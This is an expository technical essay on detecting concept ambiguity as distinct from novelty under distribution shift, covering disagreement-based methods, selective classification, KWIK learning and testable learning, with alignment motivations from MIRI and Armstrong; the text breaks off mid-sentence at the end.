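# Detecting Concept Ambiguity, as Distinct from Novelty, under Distribution Shift

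## What concept ambiguity is and how it differs from novelty

Concept ambiguity arises in machine learning when a set of training examples fits more than one rule and the rules give different answers on inputs that the model receives later. Suppose someone trains an image classifier on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier could sort these pictures without error by the animal or by the ground, and the labels don't favour either rule. But the two rules would classify a cow on sand differently. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) use this example in *Diversify and Disambiguate* to motivate a method for finding such rival rules, and they point out that the label of a single cow in the desert would settle which rule is right.

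The labelled photographs used to train the model are the *source data*. The pictures the model is given once it is in use, usually without labels, are the *target data*. A *hypothesis* is a rule from inputs to labels that a learner could adopt, such as "green ground means cow". *Concept ambiguity* is the state in which several hypotheses fit the source data but label some target inputs differently. The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs on which at least two of these hypotheses differ.

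More formally, Lee and colleagues take a class F of possible predictors and define its ε-optimal set as every f in F whose expected loss on the source distribution is at most ε, for some small ε. By definition, the members of this set make nearly identical predictions on source data, so fresh data from the same source cannot separate them. Ordinary validation therefore cannot show which rule a model has learned, because the animal rule and the ground rule both score perfectly on new images of cows on grass and camels on sand. Lee and colleagues then take a finite set of unlabelled target inputs and count two predictors as equivalent if they agree on every one. If the ε-optimal set contains more than one group of equivalent predictors, the source data are ambiguous with respect to those inputs. For a farm that only photographs cows in meadows, the animal rule and the ground rule are equivalent,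 and it makes no difference which one the model has.

The possible harm from learning the wrong concept depends on the *mix rate*, the share of target inputs on which the candidate concepts disagree. If 100 of 1,000 target photographs show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the mix rate is 10%, and a model that classifies by the ground gets exactly those 100 wrong.

In the example so far, the ground predicts the label without exception. This is a *complete spurious correlation*, "spurious" because nobody meant the ground to count. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) had already used the same animals for a milder case, in which perhaps 80% of the cows in one collection stand in green pastures. The remaining cows break the link, which makes the correlation *incomplete*. Predicting from the ground now produces errors on the source data, so a learner that allows no errors must go by the animal.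 Real learners may still go by the ground, because they tolerate errors or memorise the exceptions.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) varies the strength of the correlation between a shortcut and the label. The experiment inserts actors' names into film reviews, assigning Morgan Freeman to positive reviews and Adam Sandler to negative ones. Its "shortcut purity" is the probability that an inserted name is the one assigned to the review's label, and the two training sets have purities of 1.0 and 0.85. Even at 1.0, the correlation is complete only in reviews with an inserted name, and the insertion frequency is 5%, so a rule based on names alone cannot label most reviews. The rival hypothesis to worry about is a mixed rule that follows the sentiment of the text unless one of the two names appears.

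### Four photographs

An input is *novel* if it was improbable or absent under the source distribution. *Label ambiguity* is uncertainty that remains even when the concept is fixed, as with a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Four photographs show how these differ from concept ambiguity.

| Photograph | Unlike the source data? | Animal rule | Ground rule | What is in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
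| Cow on grass | No | Cow | Cow | Nothing |
| Cow on grass, through an unfamiliar camera | Yes | Cow | Cow | Nothing about the concept |
| Cow on sand | Yes, in the combination | Cow | Camel | Which concept applies |
| Animal and ground both blurred past recognition | Possibly | No firm answer | No firm answer | The label, under either concept |

The unfamiliar camera may still cause errors, since an odd tint can make a network misclassify a picture whichever rule it has learned. But that would be a failure to apply a concept, and a person's label of "cow" would not help determine whether the concept refers to the animal or the ground.

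The cow on sand is also novel, which makes ambiguity easy to confuse with novelty. If two rules both fit the source distribution perfectly, they can differ only on inputs that the source practically never produces, since otherwise one of them would misclassify some source inputs. Every input in the disagreement region is therefore novel in some respect. But a novel input need not be ambiguous. The picture from the unfamiliar camera is novel, yet the rules agree on it. A perfect novelty detector would flag both pictures without indicating which one needs a decision about the concept. It might not even rank the cow on sand as more novel, because cows and sand are both familiar and only the pairing is new.

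*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) precisely defines the kind of ambiguity found in the blurred picture. An input x is truly ambiguous if and only if P(c | x) is above zero for more than one class c. This probability is a property of the task and is separate from the model's confidence, which can be low on a picture that any expert would find easy. The difference between ambiguity and novelty affects which examples are worth labelling. A label for the cow on sand carries over to every other cow on sand, whereas a label for the blurred picture teaches the model almost nothing. Weiss and colleagues therefore advise that in active learning, where an algorithm selects examples for a person to label, truly ambiguous inputs should be labelled last or left out.

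They also tested whether one detector can catch both label ambiguity and novelty. They generated ambiguous images of digits and clothing and ran 16 "supervisors", monitors meant to flag inputs that a network is likely to get wrong. The supervisors that did best on truly ambiguous images did worse on invalid, out-of-distribution and adversarial ones, and vice versa. This is good evidence that label ambiguity and novelty need different detectors. The test did not cover concept ambiguity, since none of its input types resembled a cow on sand.

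The standard terms for uncertainty make concept ambiguity easy to overlook. Weiss and colleagues follow common usage in dividing uncertainty into aleatoric (inherent in the task) and epistemic (removable by better training or better data), and they name out-of-distribution inputs as the primary cause of epistemic uncertainty. Doubt about the cow on sand is epistemic by this definition, because one label would remove it. But it arises because the training set didn't determine which concept was meant, and a measure of how unusual the picture is may not detect that.

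### How the problem got its name

In an older illustration, an army trains a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network does very well on photographs held back from training but fails on new ones. The pictures with tanks were taken on one day and the pictures without tanks on another, in different weather, so the network had learned to tell them apart by brightness.

The story is probably apocryphal, as *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes after collecting a quarter of a century of variants. The giveaway is sometimes the angle of the shadows and sometimes the way a laboratory developed the film. *Detecting Tanks* quotes a 1992 version in which Dreyfus and Dreyfus already call it a "legend". It likely began with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked about some early neural-network research at a conference in the 1960s.

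The story, apocryphal or not, became the stock example when researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with its operators' intentions, described the problem as a separate one. Soares and Fallenstein's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (late 2014) lists "ambiguity identification" among its technical problems. The task is to take a training set and a model of the world and find the dimensions neglected in the training data. The system should then ask its operators about cases that resemble earlier training examples but differ along the neglected dimension. For the cow classifier, such a case would be a familiar cow on a different kind of ground.

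They were worried about values more than animals. If operators rate scenes of happy people as good and scenes of needless suffering as bad, the simplest rule that fits may favour anything human-shaped that mimics happiness, including animatronic dolls. The operators could easily never think to supply a doll labelled "bad". Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, added a difficulty that every later method has had to face, which is that training data fail to cover an enormous number of dimensions, most of them irrelevant. He imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest.

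Arbital, an online encyclopaedia, defines an *inductive ambiguity* as a case where more than one *simple* concept fits the data, even if some of these concepts are much simpler than others. The "even if" clause matters because a learner that just takes the simplest fit will learn brightness. The entry also explains why ordinary querying may not reveal the ambiguity. A learner that has already settled on brightness might show its user random fields of pixels at intermediate light levels to locate the boundary exactly. The baffled user would answer "not a tank" each time, and the learner would end up with a very precise version of the wrong concept.

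The best-known statement came in 2016, when Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, put "inductive ambiguity identification" first among eight research topics. The aim was a system that detects, and reports to its users, cases where the classification of test data is "highly under-determined from the training data". They had strong guarantees in mind, of the sort found in KWIK learning, a framework for learners that must recognise what they do not know. (The alignment texts differ on the weather, incidentally. Soares has the tanks under cloud and Arbital has them in sunshine, while in Taylor and colleagues' version the Soviet tanks get the sun and the American ones the cloud.)

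Taylor and colleagues were more hopeful about queries than Arbital. They describe an active learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the labels so far and requests labels for examples that would rule some of them out. The label for an American tank photographed in sunshine would eliminate brightness at once. The two accounts are compatible, because a learner can identify this query as useful only if its hypotheses include both "tank type" and "brightness". The same condition limits the Bayesian remedy that Taylor and colleagues discuss. A classifier with a variable for how much light levels matter would automatically become uncertain about a Soviet tank under cloud, but they say the difficult part is having the right variables.

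The 2016 agenda did not distinguish ambiguity from novelty very sharply. Taylor and colleagues equated the underlying technical challenge with what other researchers called robustness to distributional change, for which the remedies included detecting novelty and then acting cautiously. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the agenda, described this correspondence as only rough. It also distinguished ambiguity identification from conservative concepts, which exclude unclear cases by default. For example, a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty might be unsure whether cats are food. It would stop and ask if it used ambiguity identification, but would assume they are not if it used a conservative concept.

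### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later of Aligned AI, turned the problem into a more definite task. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview by Daniel Filan, he uses "model splintering" for the breakdown of the features on which someone built a goal or reward, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the concept past that breakdown. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) reserves the term "value extrapolation" for cases where the concept is a value, a preference or a reward function. Some concepts have one obvious extension, as when a car in a new colour is still a car, but temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of warmth.

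The machine must detect that features which used to occur together no longer do, and then generate several candidates for what its labels could have meant. A person can choose among the candidates. In Armstrong's toy case, the origin of the HappyFaces data, smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces have the word "sad". Lee and colleagues also separate generating candidates from choosing one. Their *diversification* step trains several predictors that all fit the source labels but differ on unlabelled target data, and their *disambiguation* step uses extra information to pick one.

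In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman turned the tank story into an experiment. They fine-tuned a pretrained image model on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. The model separated the training images perfectly but misclassified images in an unlabelled set where the link with brightness was weaker. Their algorithm produced a second classifier that also fitted the labels, and they displayed the unlabelled images on which the two classifiers disagreed most. Two of these images were enough for a person to see that one classifier relied on brightness and the other on tanks. The post gives neither error rates nor a description of the algorithm, so it illustrates the idea without testing it. The example does show that the method depends on the mix rate, because if every unlabelled image had repeated the original pattern, none would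 have distinguished the classifiers.

Armstrong describes a problem similar to Soares's wind patterns, using a set of images in which a handwritten 0 sits above another 0, or a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A network could use hundreds, since each curve of each digit predicts the label by itself. Armstrong would use unlabelled data to choose among these features. If the data include images with a 0 above a 1, the distinction that matters is top versus bottom. Filan raised the harder case that any concept could in principle flip its meaning once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and the blockchain reaches a new length nearly every day. Armstrong replied that one should ignore such flips unless some evidence points to them, as people do with empirical predictions. This is sensible, but it depends on a prior judgement about which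 changes are relevant, and he grants that humans make that judgement.

### Three separate questions

For a cow on sand, we can ask whether there is any ambiguity, which concept this particular model learned, and which concept the person who supplied the labels intended. A method that answers one of these questions may not help with the others.

Whether ambiguity exists depends on the data and the available hypotheses, so it cannot be determined from one model's behaviour. A classifier trained on the cow and camel photographs may happen to rely on the animal and label every target picture correctly. The source data would still be ambiguous, and another training run might produce a classifier that relies on the ground.

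We can test what a model has learned by showing it a cow on sand and seeing which label it predicts. This requires images that separate the candidate concepts, but not a judgement about which concept is right. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, likewise treats the data and the model separately. It first finds attributes that shift the frequency of a label in the training data, so that P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y), and then tests which of them the trained classifier relies on, possibly only a few. The inequality alone cannot identify the unintended attributes, because the shape of a cow satisfies it just as well as the grass does, so someone has to judge that the grass is the artefact.

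Information about which concept was intended has to come from outside the labelled examples. Lee and colleagues get it by requesting labels for the target inputs on which the predictors disagree most, or by having a person inspect which part of the image each predictor depends on. Paul Christiano, in a comment on the Arbital entry, thought that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could often predict what a human would say about two proposed classifications, so the difficulty lies in making the system want to ask. That may be right for tanks and cows, where the human has an answer ready, but in some of Armstrong's examples nobody does. He suggests that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between human and non-human is fairly clear, and that they would be much harder to apply if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers. An operator asked whether Neanderthals count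 as human would have to work out an answer on the spot.

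## What can be proved about hypotheses that fit the same data

The *version space* is the set of hypotheses in a learner's class that label every source example correctly. For the cow and camel photographs, it contains both the animal rule and the ground rule. The class and the source data determine the version space and therefore the disagreement region, so we can prove results about where ambiguity can occur and how a learner can avoid errors despite it.

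If two hypotheses, f and g, are each wrong on at most a fraction ε of the source data, they disagree on at most 2ε of it, because at least one of them is wrong wherever their labels differ. With ε = 1%, we should expect them to disagree on at most 20 of 1,000 fresh source photographs, and on 20 only if they never err on the same photograph.

The bound also limits disagreement on target data. If no kind of input is more than R times as common in the target as in the source, then f and g disagree on at most 2εR of the target. For example, two rules with error rates of 0.1% can have a mix rate of 10% only if some kinds of input are at least 50 times as common in the target as in the source.

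The 2ε bound applies to one pair at a time. For k hypotheses, the inputs on which any of them disagree make up at most kε of the source, but for an infinite class there may be no useful bound. For example, a class could contain the animal rule and, for every possible photograph, a variant that reverses the answer on that photograph alone. Each variant is almost perfect, yet for every photograph there is a variant that gets it wrong. Taylor and colleagues mention a measure of this effect, the *disagreement coefficient*, which Hanneke introduced in 2007. It is based on the hypotheses that differ from the correct one on at most a fraction r of the source. The coefficient is the share of inputs on which at least one of these hypotheses differs from the correct one, divided by r, for the r that makes this ratio largest. It is 2 for straight lines through the origin of a plane when the data lie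 evenly in all directions, and it is infinite for the class of one-photograph exceptions if every photograph has negligible probability.

Label noise also weakens the bound. If 30% of the source labels are wrong at random, even the correct rule has an error rate of 30%, and the bound allows two rules with that error rate to disagree on up to 60% of the source.

### The quadrant example

Lee and colleagues use a two-dimensional problem simple enough to work out by hand. Each input is a point (x1, x2). The source points fill the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, and the target points fill all four. Let the lower-right points be labeled "plus" and the upper-left points "minus". Let the hypotheses be straight lines through the origin, with plus on one side and minus on the other.

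One fitting hypothesis uses only the sign of x1 and labels a point plus when x1 is positive. Another uses only the sign of x2 and labels a point plus when x2 is negative. They agree on every source point. In the upper right, where both coordinates are positive, the x1 rule gives plus and the x2 rule gives minus. In the lower left, the labels are reversed. If the target points are spread evenly in all directions, the two rules disagree on half of them.

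All the other fitting lines lie between these two. Any line through the origin gives a rule "plus when w1·x1 + w2·x2 > 0", which fits the source only if w1 ≥ 0 and w2 ≤ 0. Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads on this problem and obtained 20 linear boundaries that together spanned the set of fitting lines.

If all the source points lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, the target point (1000, −1000) is entirely novel. But every fitting line classifies it as plus, because 1000·w1 − 1000·w2 is positive for all of them. The point (0.1, 0.1) is barely more than 0.1 from the nearest source points, yet the x1 rule and the x2 rule disagree on it. A detector that scores points by their distance from the source data would give the far point the higher score, although only the near one is ambiguous.

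This depends on the hypotheses being straight lines, because a curved boundary could fit the source data and still put (1000, −1000) on the minus side.

### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

If the data are noise-free and the correct rule is in the version space, any label on which the whole version space agrees must be correct. A learner can therefore avoid all errors by answering only in those cases. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyses classifiers that may decline to answer and describes the trade-off between their error rate and their coverage, the share of inputs they answer.

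The zero-error argument works for any target distribution because it does not depend on where the inputs come from, but high coverage is hard to achieve. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1990 result by Kivinen showing that a learner that must make no errors and reject few inputs needs an exponential number of examples, even for a class as simple as rectangles, with a uniform distribution and no shift.

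With noisy labels, the correct rule may misclassify some training examples and so be excluded from the version space. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener replace the noise-free assumption with a Bernstein condition, which roughly means that any hypothesis almost as accurate as the best one must make mostly the same predictions. A learner that may abstain can then match the best hypothesis in the class wherever it answers. The region where it abstains shrinks at a rate of B·θ·(1/√m)^β, where m is the number of labelled examples, θ is the disagreement coefficient, and B and β come from the Bernstein condition. If β is 1, four times as many labels halve the bound on this region. The method requires finding the hypothesis with the fewest errors on noisy data, which is computationally hard in general.

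*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applied the idea to a program that translates questions into database queries. Suppose the training phrases are "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". The phrase "area of Ohio" is new, but if each word contributes its own part of the query, the training phrases determine its translation, which is that of "cities in Ohio" minus that of "cities in Iowa" plus that of "area of Iowa".

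The training phrases are consistent with four mappings from words to query terms, because either "area" or "of" could mean *area*, and either "cities" or "in" could mean *city*. All four mappings translate "area of Ohio" identically, so the learner can answer without knowing which is right. They differ on "area in Ohio", where the learner has to output "don't know". Both phrases are new combinations of familiar words, but only the second is ambiguous. The cow on sand example has nothing comparable to the phrases' additive structure to determine the answer.

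A learner can't list every mapping that fits the data when there are infinitely many. Khani and colleagues allow fractional counts of query terms, so that the mappings that fit form a convex set. They compare only two of these mappings, one from the interior of the set and one chosen at random from a small ball around it. If the two agree on an input, then with probability 1 all the others agree on it too. The proof relies on the predictions being linear, so it doesn't show that when two neural networks agree on an input, all other networks that fit the data would also agree.

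The method still reached 100% precision on GeoQuery, a standard set of geography questions that violates its assumptions. It recovered 70% of the individual query terms and 59% of the complete queries. To handle noise, the learner can allow for a certain number of corrupted training outputs, but then more mappings fit the data and they agree on fewer inputs. In the version with fractional counts, the set of mappings grows in every direction, and the mappings no longer agree on any input.

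In KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning, the learner can ask for labels as it goes. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presents it as a game. The learner knows a class of models that contains the true one, and inputs arrive one at a time. The correct answer for each input is a probability, such as the chance that a person would label a picture as a cat. The learner can give an estimate, but it loses if the estimate is off by more than ε. Or it can output ⊥, meaning "ambiguous", and see one label drawn with the true probability. It must avoid losing without using ⊥ too often. The learner keeps the models that have done well so far and outputs ⊥ when they differ by more than ε on the new input.

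In the noise-free version with k possible rules, the learner outputs ⊥ and asks for the label only when the remaining rules disagree. Each label therefore eliminates at least one rule, so the learner asks at most k − 1 questions. This bound holds for inputs in any order and from any distribution.

This freedom makes some very simple classes unlearnable. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that learners in these online settings cannot learn even intervals on a line. An adversary can keep choosing points between the last known positive and the nearest known negative, where every point is ambiguous. Taylor and colleagues note that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and low-dimensional linear models, and that the guarantees hold only if the correct model is in the class. They also cite work by Szita and Szepesvári on dropping that requirement. Without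 it, the number of labels can grow exponentially with the dimension, even for a linear class.

### Measuring disagreement across the target data

Other guarantees concern the average error over the whole target distribution. Ben-David and colleagues compare the source S and the target T through pairs of hypotheses in a class H. Their *HΔH-divergence* is

d(S, T) = 2 · sup |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|,

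where the supremum (in effect, the maximum) runs over all pairs h and h′ in H. It is twice the largest difference between how often a pair disagrees on the source and how often it disagrees on the target. The target error of any h in H is then at most its source error, plus half the divergence, plus λ. This last term is the smallest combined source and target error that any single hypothesis in H achieves.

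In the quadrant example, the x1 rule and the x2 rule always agree on the source but disagree on half of the target. If the source points also lie evenly across the directions they cover, no pair of lines has a larger difference between its disagreement rates on the source and the target, so half the divergence is 50%. The source error is zero, and λ is also zero if the correct rule is one of the lines. The bound on target error is therefore 50%, which is exactly the x1 rule's error if the x2 rule is correct.

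If the target points instead lie in the original two quadrants, in the same directions as the source points but a thousand times further from the origin, source and target no longer overlap. The divergence is still zero, because every pair of lines disagrees equally often on source and target.

The divergence can also be high when there is no ambiguity. Suppose all the target points lie in a narrow wedge in the middle of the lower-right quadrant, where every line that fits the source labels classifies points as plus. Two lines, one on each side of the wedge, disagree on all the target points and on very few source points, so the divergence is close to its maximum of 2. Neither line fits the source labels, but the definition includes every pair in the class.

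*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) proposes a measure that does use the source labels. For each candidate f, it subtracts the source error of f from the share of target inputs on which the trained predictor h disagrees with f. The largest of these differences is the *shift multiaccuracy error*, which can be computed without target labels. The target error of h is at most the shift multiaccuracy error plus λ.

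Concept ambiguity sets a lower bound on this measure. If two candidates fit the source perfectly and have a mix rate of m, then h must disagree with at least one of them on at least m/2 of the target. In the quadrant example, m is 50%, so the lower bound is 25%. The diagonal line halfway between the x1 rule and the x2 rule achieves this bound, since it would be wrong on a quarter of the target data whichever rule is correct.

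No measure of this kind can remove λ, because λ depends on the unseen target labels. If the correct label for a cow on grass changed after deployment, λ would rise but the unlabelled photographs would look the same. Relatively few samples are enough to estimate the divergence when the class has a small *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. But *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) reports that all known algorithms for computing such distances take exponential time, even for halfspaces, the higher-dimensional version of our lines.

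### Rejecting inputs, or the whole target set

Goldwasser and colleagues developed Rejectron, an algorithm that uses disagreement between classifiers to decide which inputs to reject, with a guarantee for any target distribution. It first trains a classifier h on the source labels. It then looks for another classifier c that agrees with h on all the source examples and disagrees with it on as many target examples as possible. It rejects every input on which h and c differ, and repeats the search on the rest until no such c disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the target examples.

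The proof works because the algorithm could choose the correct rule f as c, since f agrees with h on the source. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the target examples, counting only those not yet rejected, f would disagree with h on all of those errors and the search would have continued. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the target examples, so the algorithm needs at most 1/ε rounds.

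Each search is an ordinary training run on an artificial dataset. The dataset contains many copies of every source example, labelled by h, and one copy of every remaining target example, with the opposite of h's label. A classifier that minimises errors on these data will agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target wherever it can. The disagreement losses used with neural networks have a similar purpose. In the quadrant example, if h is the x1 rule, the search finds the x2 rule, and Rejectron rejects the upper-right and lower-left quadrants but still answers at (1000, −1000).

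The guarantee covers two rates. With n labelled source examples, n unlabelled target examples and a class of VC dimension d, h misclassifies and fails to reject at most 2ε* of the target, and Rejectron rejects at most ε* of the source, where

ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n

and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For lines through the origin, d is 2. With δ = 5% and 10,000 examples of each kind, ε* is about 13%, which allows a target error of 26%. A million examples of each kind reduce ε* to about 1.5%. Ordinary learning without shift improves faster, at a rate of about d/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower √(d/n) rate is unavoidable for some classes.

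These results place no absolute limit on rejections in the target. No such limit is possible, because half of the target is in dispute in the quadrant example. The results also assume that the labelling rule stays the same and belongs to the class. If the best hypothesis has an error of η on both source and target, no learner can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below the order of √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%.

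Their second algorithm, URejectron, ignores the source labels. It searches for any two hypotheses that agree on the source inputs and disagree on many target inputs. It may reject inputs unnecessarily because it considers pairs that the labels would have ruled out. They tested it on handwritten letters, with only lower-case letters in the source and both cases in the target. It was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals. This tests novelty detection, since the lower-case letters were not ambiguous between two concepts.

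In *testable learning with distribution shift*, which Klivans and colleagues introduced in 2023, the learner accepts or rejects the target set as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must have a target error of at most ε. If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it must accept with high probability. One of their methods compares the moments of the source and target inputs (averages of products such as x1² or x1·x2) and rejects the target set if any differ too much. Another narrows down which halfspaces could be correct and counts the target points whose labels are still uncertain.

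Moment matching does not separate ambiguity from novelty. In the quadrant example, the average of x1·x2 is negative in the source and zero in the target, so the learner rejects. It would also reject if all the target points lay far out in the original two quadrants, because the average of x1² would be very large. The definition permits this second rejection because it requires acceptance only when there is no shift. Counting uncertain points instead would lead the learner to accept the far-out points, but for halfspaces that need not pass through the origin, this method can require a number of samples exponential in the dimension.

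The efficient algorithms also assume a convenient source distribution in which the features vary independently, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution over bit strings. A Gaussian source would have put examples in all four quadrants and settled the choice between the x1 rule and the x2 rule. This assumption excludes source data in which grass always accompanies cows.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that some such assumption is necessary. Without one, any efficient learner that rejects whole target sets can be converted into one that rejects individual inputs. The reverse conversion was already known. When a learner rejects a target set, it has detected a statistical difference between source and target, which the conversion amplifies by dividing the inputs into regions. Earlier work had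 found that rejecting individual inputs is computationally hard for halfspaces, so rejecting whole target sets must be hard as well. However, if the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the target data, an efficient algorithm exists for halfspaces with any source and target.

For convenient source distributions, the algorithms have become much faster. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that join several lists of conditions with "or". For a rule of size s over d binary features, it reduces the running time for rejecting individual inputs from roughly d to the power √s to roughly d to the power (log s)². The algorithm uses polynomials weighted by the classifier's predictions to find a set of inputs that is much more common in the target than in the source, rejects that set,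 and repeats. The paper also extends the result to learners that must accept a target set whose distribution is close to the source, even if not identical, and so cannot reject every detectable shift.

### Why the hypothesis class matters

If the class of hypotheses is too rich, disagreement among those that fit the source data can't distinguish ambiguity from novelty. Suppose the class contains every function from photographs to the labels "cow" and "camel". If a function fits the source data, reversing its label for one photograph outside that data gives another function that fits just as well. The fitting functions therefore form pairs that differ only on this photograph, and exactly half of them label it a cow. A new picture of a cow on grass is then as ambiguous as one of a cow on sand, and the disagreement region contains every photograph the learner hasn't seen.

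The numerical guarantees fail for the same reason. With a million examples, Rejectron's ε* exceeds 100% once the VC dimension passes about 8,600. A network that could memorise any set of labels for those million examples has a VC dimension of at least a million. Stavropoulos finds that when no hypothesis fits perfectly, the number of examples needed for testable learning depends in a similar way on the *Rademacher complexity* of the class, which measures how well its members can match random labels.

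A useful detector of ambiguity must therefore exclude some hypotheses or give them less weight. Excluding hypotheses risks removing the correct rule, and the zero-error guarantees hold only if that rule remains. A larger class of hypotheses is more likely to contain the correct rule, but its members agree on fewer inputs. Each time Khani and colleagues relaxed a constraint on their mappings to speed up the computation, precision stayed at 100% but the program answered fewer questions.

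A prior gives some hypotheses less weight without excluding them. Suppose each extra bit in a rule's description halves its weight. If it takes 20 bits to specify an exception for one photograph, the rule with the exception has about a millionth of the original's weight. The pairs of functions that made every new photograph ambiguous then hardly matter. The animal rule and the ground rule are both short, so the cow on sand remains ambiguous. Neural networks also tend to favour simple rules, but standard training returns only one rule. The source data cannot be used to check whether a prior is right, because all the rules it ranks fit those data.

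The MIRI talk gives a bound on the risk when the prior is wrong. Let Q be the system's prior over labelling rules and P the unknown true one, and assume that Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f. Then the probability of a disastrous error under P is at most k times its probability under Q. If k is 1,000 and the system keeps the probability under Q to at most one in a million, the true probability is at most one in a thousand. MIRI described its early results with this assumption as somewhat promising, at least for some tasks in which the system learns from labelled examples one at a time. But the assumption fails for every k if Q gives zero probability to the concept the operators intended.

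## What unlabelled deployment data can and cannot reveal

Suppose the deployed cow and camel classifier has received 1,000 unlabelled photographs. We can check whether the animal rule and the ground rule give different answers for any of them, and which rule the classifier follows when they do. But we cannot learn from these photographs which rule the labeller had in mind.

### Whether the candidates come apart

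If we have a working version of each candidate rule, we can run both on the photographs and count the conflicts. If 1,000 photographs produce 100 conflicts, the mix rate is about 10%, give or take two percentage points. Given enough photographs, we can detect conflicts at any mix rate r above zero. The chance that n randomly drawn photographs contain no conflicts is (1 − r)^n. If r is 0.1%, this chance is 37% for 1,000 photographs and below 1% for 5,000. Unlabelled inputs are usually easy to collect, so we can usually find even rare conflicts.

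The mix rate, meaning the share of target inputs on which the real concepts disagree, is harder to estimate without explicit candidates for those concepts. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, train several classifiers that all fit the source labels but disagree on at least an assumed share of the target. They repeat the training with different assumed shares and measure the loss on held-out data. In theory, the loss stays level until the assumed share exceeds the true mix rate, then rises because the classifiers have to disagree on inputs where the real concepts agree. The signal was very strong on synthetic image datasets and moderately strong on realistic ones. But Daniels and colleagues chose their cut-off for reading the mix rate from the loss using the true mix rates and the test results, so we don't know how well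 the method would work for someone with only unlabelled data.

They also warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree because of some unrelated feature. In that case, the disagreement shows that two rules make different predictions on the target data, but a person still has to judge whether either rule is a plausible reading of the labels.

### Which candidate the model follows

With only two possible labels, a model must match one of the two candidate rules on every input where they disagree. If the classifier gives the ground rule's answer on 96 of the 100 disputed photographs, it is mostly relying on the ground.

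An even split suggests that neither candidate describes the model. In the quadrant example, the diagonal line matches the x1 rule on half of the disputed points and the x2 rule on the other half. A lopsided split can also mislead if the list of candidates is too short. A classifier that uses the picture's overall colour would match the ground rule almost everywhere, and we would notice the difference only if we had included colour as a candidate.

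### Why unlabelled data cannot identify the intended concept

The two candidate concepts, C1 and C2, agree on every source input, so the labelled source data are the same whether the labeller meant C1 or C2. The target inputs are also the same in both cases, because they have no labels. The learner therefore receives the same data whichever concept the labeller meant.

A learner that picks C1 with probability p in one world must therefore also pick it with probability p in the other. Its chances of being right in the two worlds are p and 1 − p, so in at least one of them it does no better than a coin toss. More unlabelled data, a larger network or a better algorithm would not change this. Daniels and colleagues call the intended concept "fundamentally underspecified". They aim instead to train one classifier per concept, and treat the matching of classifiers to concepts as unknown. To score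 their method, they need labelled test data to determine that matching.

The argument assumes that the correlation is complete in the source data, because a single correctly labelled cow on sand there would distinguish the two worlds. It also assumes that the choice of target inputs does not depend on the intended concept. If a farmer picked the target photographs because each one shows a cow, the selection would act as a label.

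A preference for simpler rules can also break the tie, but like any prior it is an assumption. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) makes a similar point about estimating accuracy. No method can bound a model's error under distribution shift without assumptions, and anyone who relies on an estimate from unlabelled data implicitly assumes that whatever made the method work on earlier shifts will hold for the next one.

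### How many labels are needed

If the two candidates are exact, meaning that one of them is the intended concept and we can apply both without error, the label of a single disputed input, one on which they disagree, identifies the intended concept. If we label inputs drawn at random, we need enough of them to include at least one disputed input. When a fraction r of inputs is disputed, the probability that n random inputs include none is (1 − r)^n, so 95% assurance requires n large enough to make this at most 5%.

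| Mix rate | Random labels needed for 95% assurance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For a small mix rate r, the number is close to 3/r. Deliberately choosing a disputed input reduces it to one in every row. This choice requires no labels, because we can see where the candidates disagree.

Trained predictors are rarely exact. Suppose two predictors disagree on some inputs, and one of them is right on 90% of those. Labelling one of these inputs identifies the better predictor 90% of the time, and taking the majority over three labels raises this to 97%.

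Lee and colleagues give a more general guarantee for random labels. Suppose there are N heads (output layers that act as separate predictors), and the best has a target error rate lower than the second best by a gap g. Then the head with the fewest errors on n labelled target inputs is the best one with probability at least 1 − δ if

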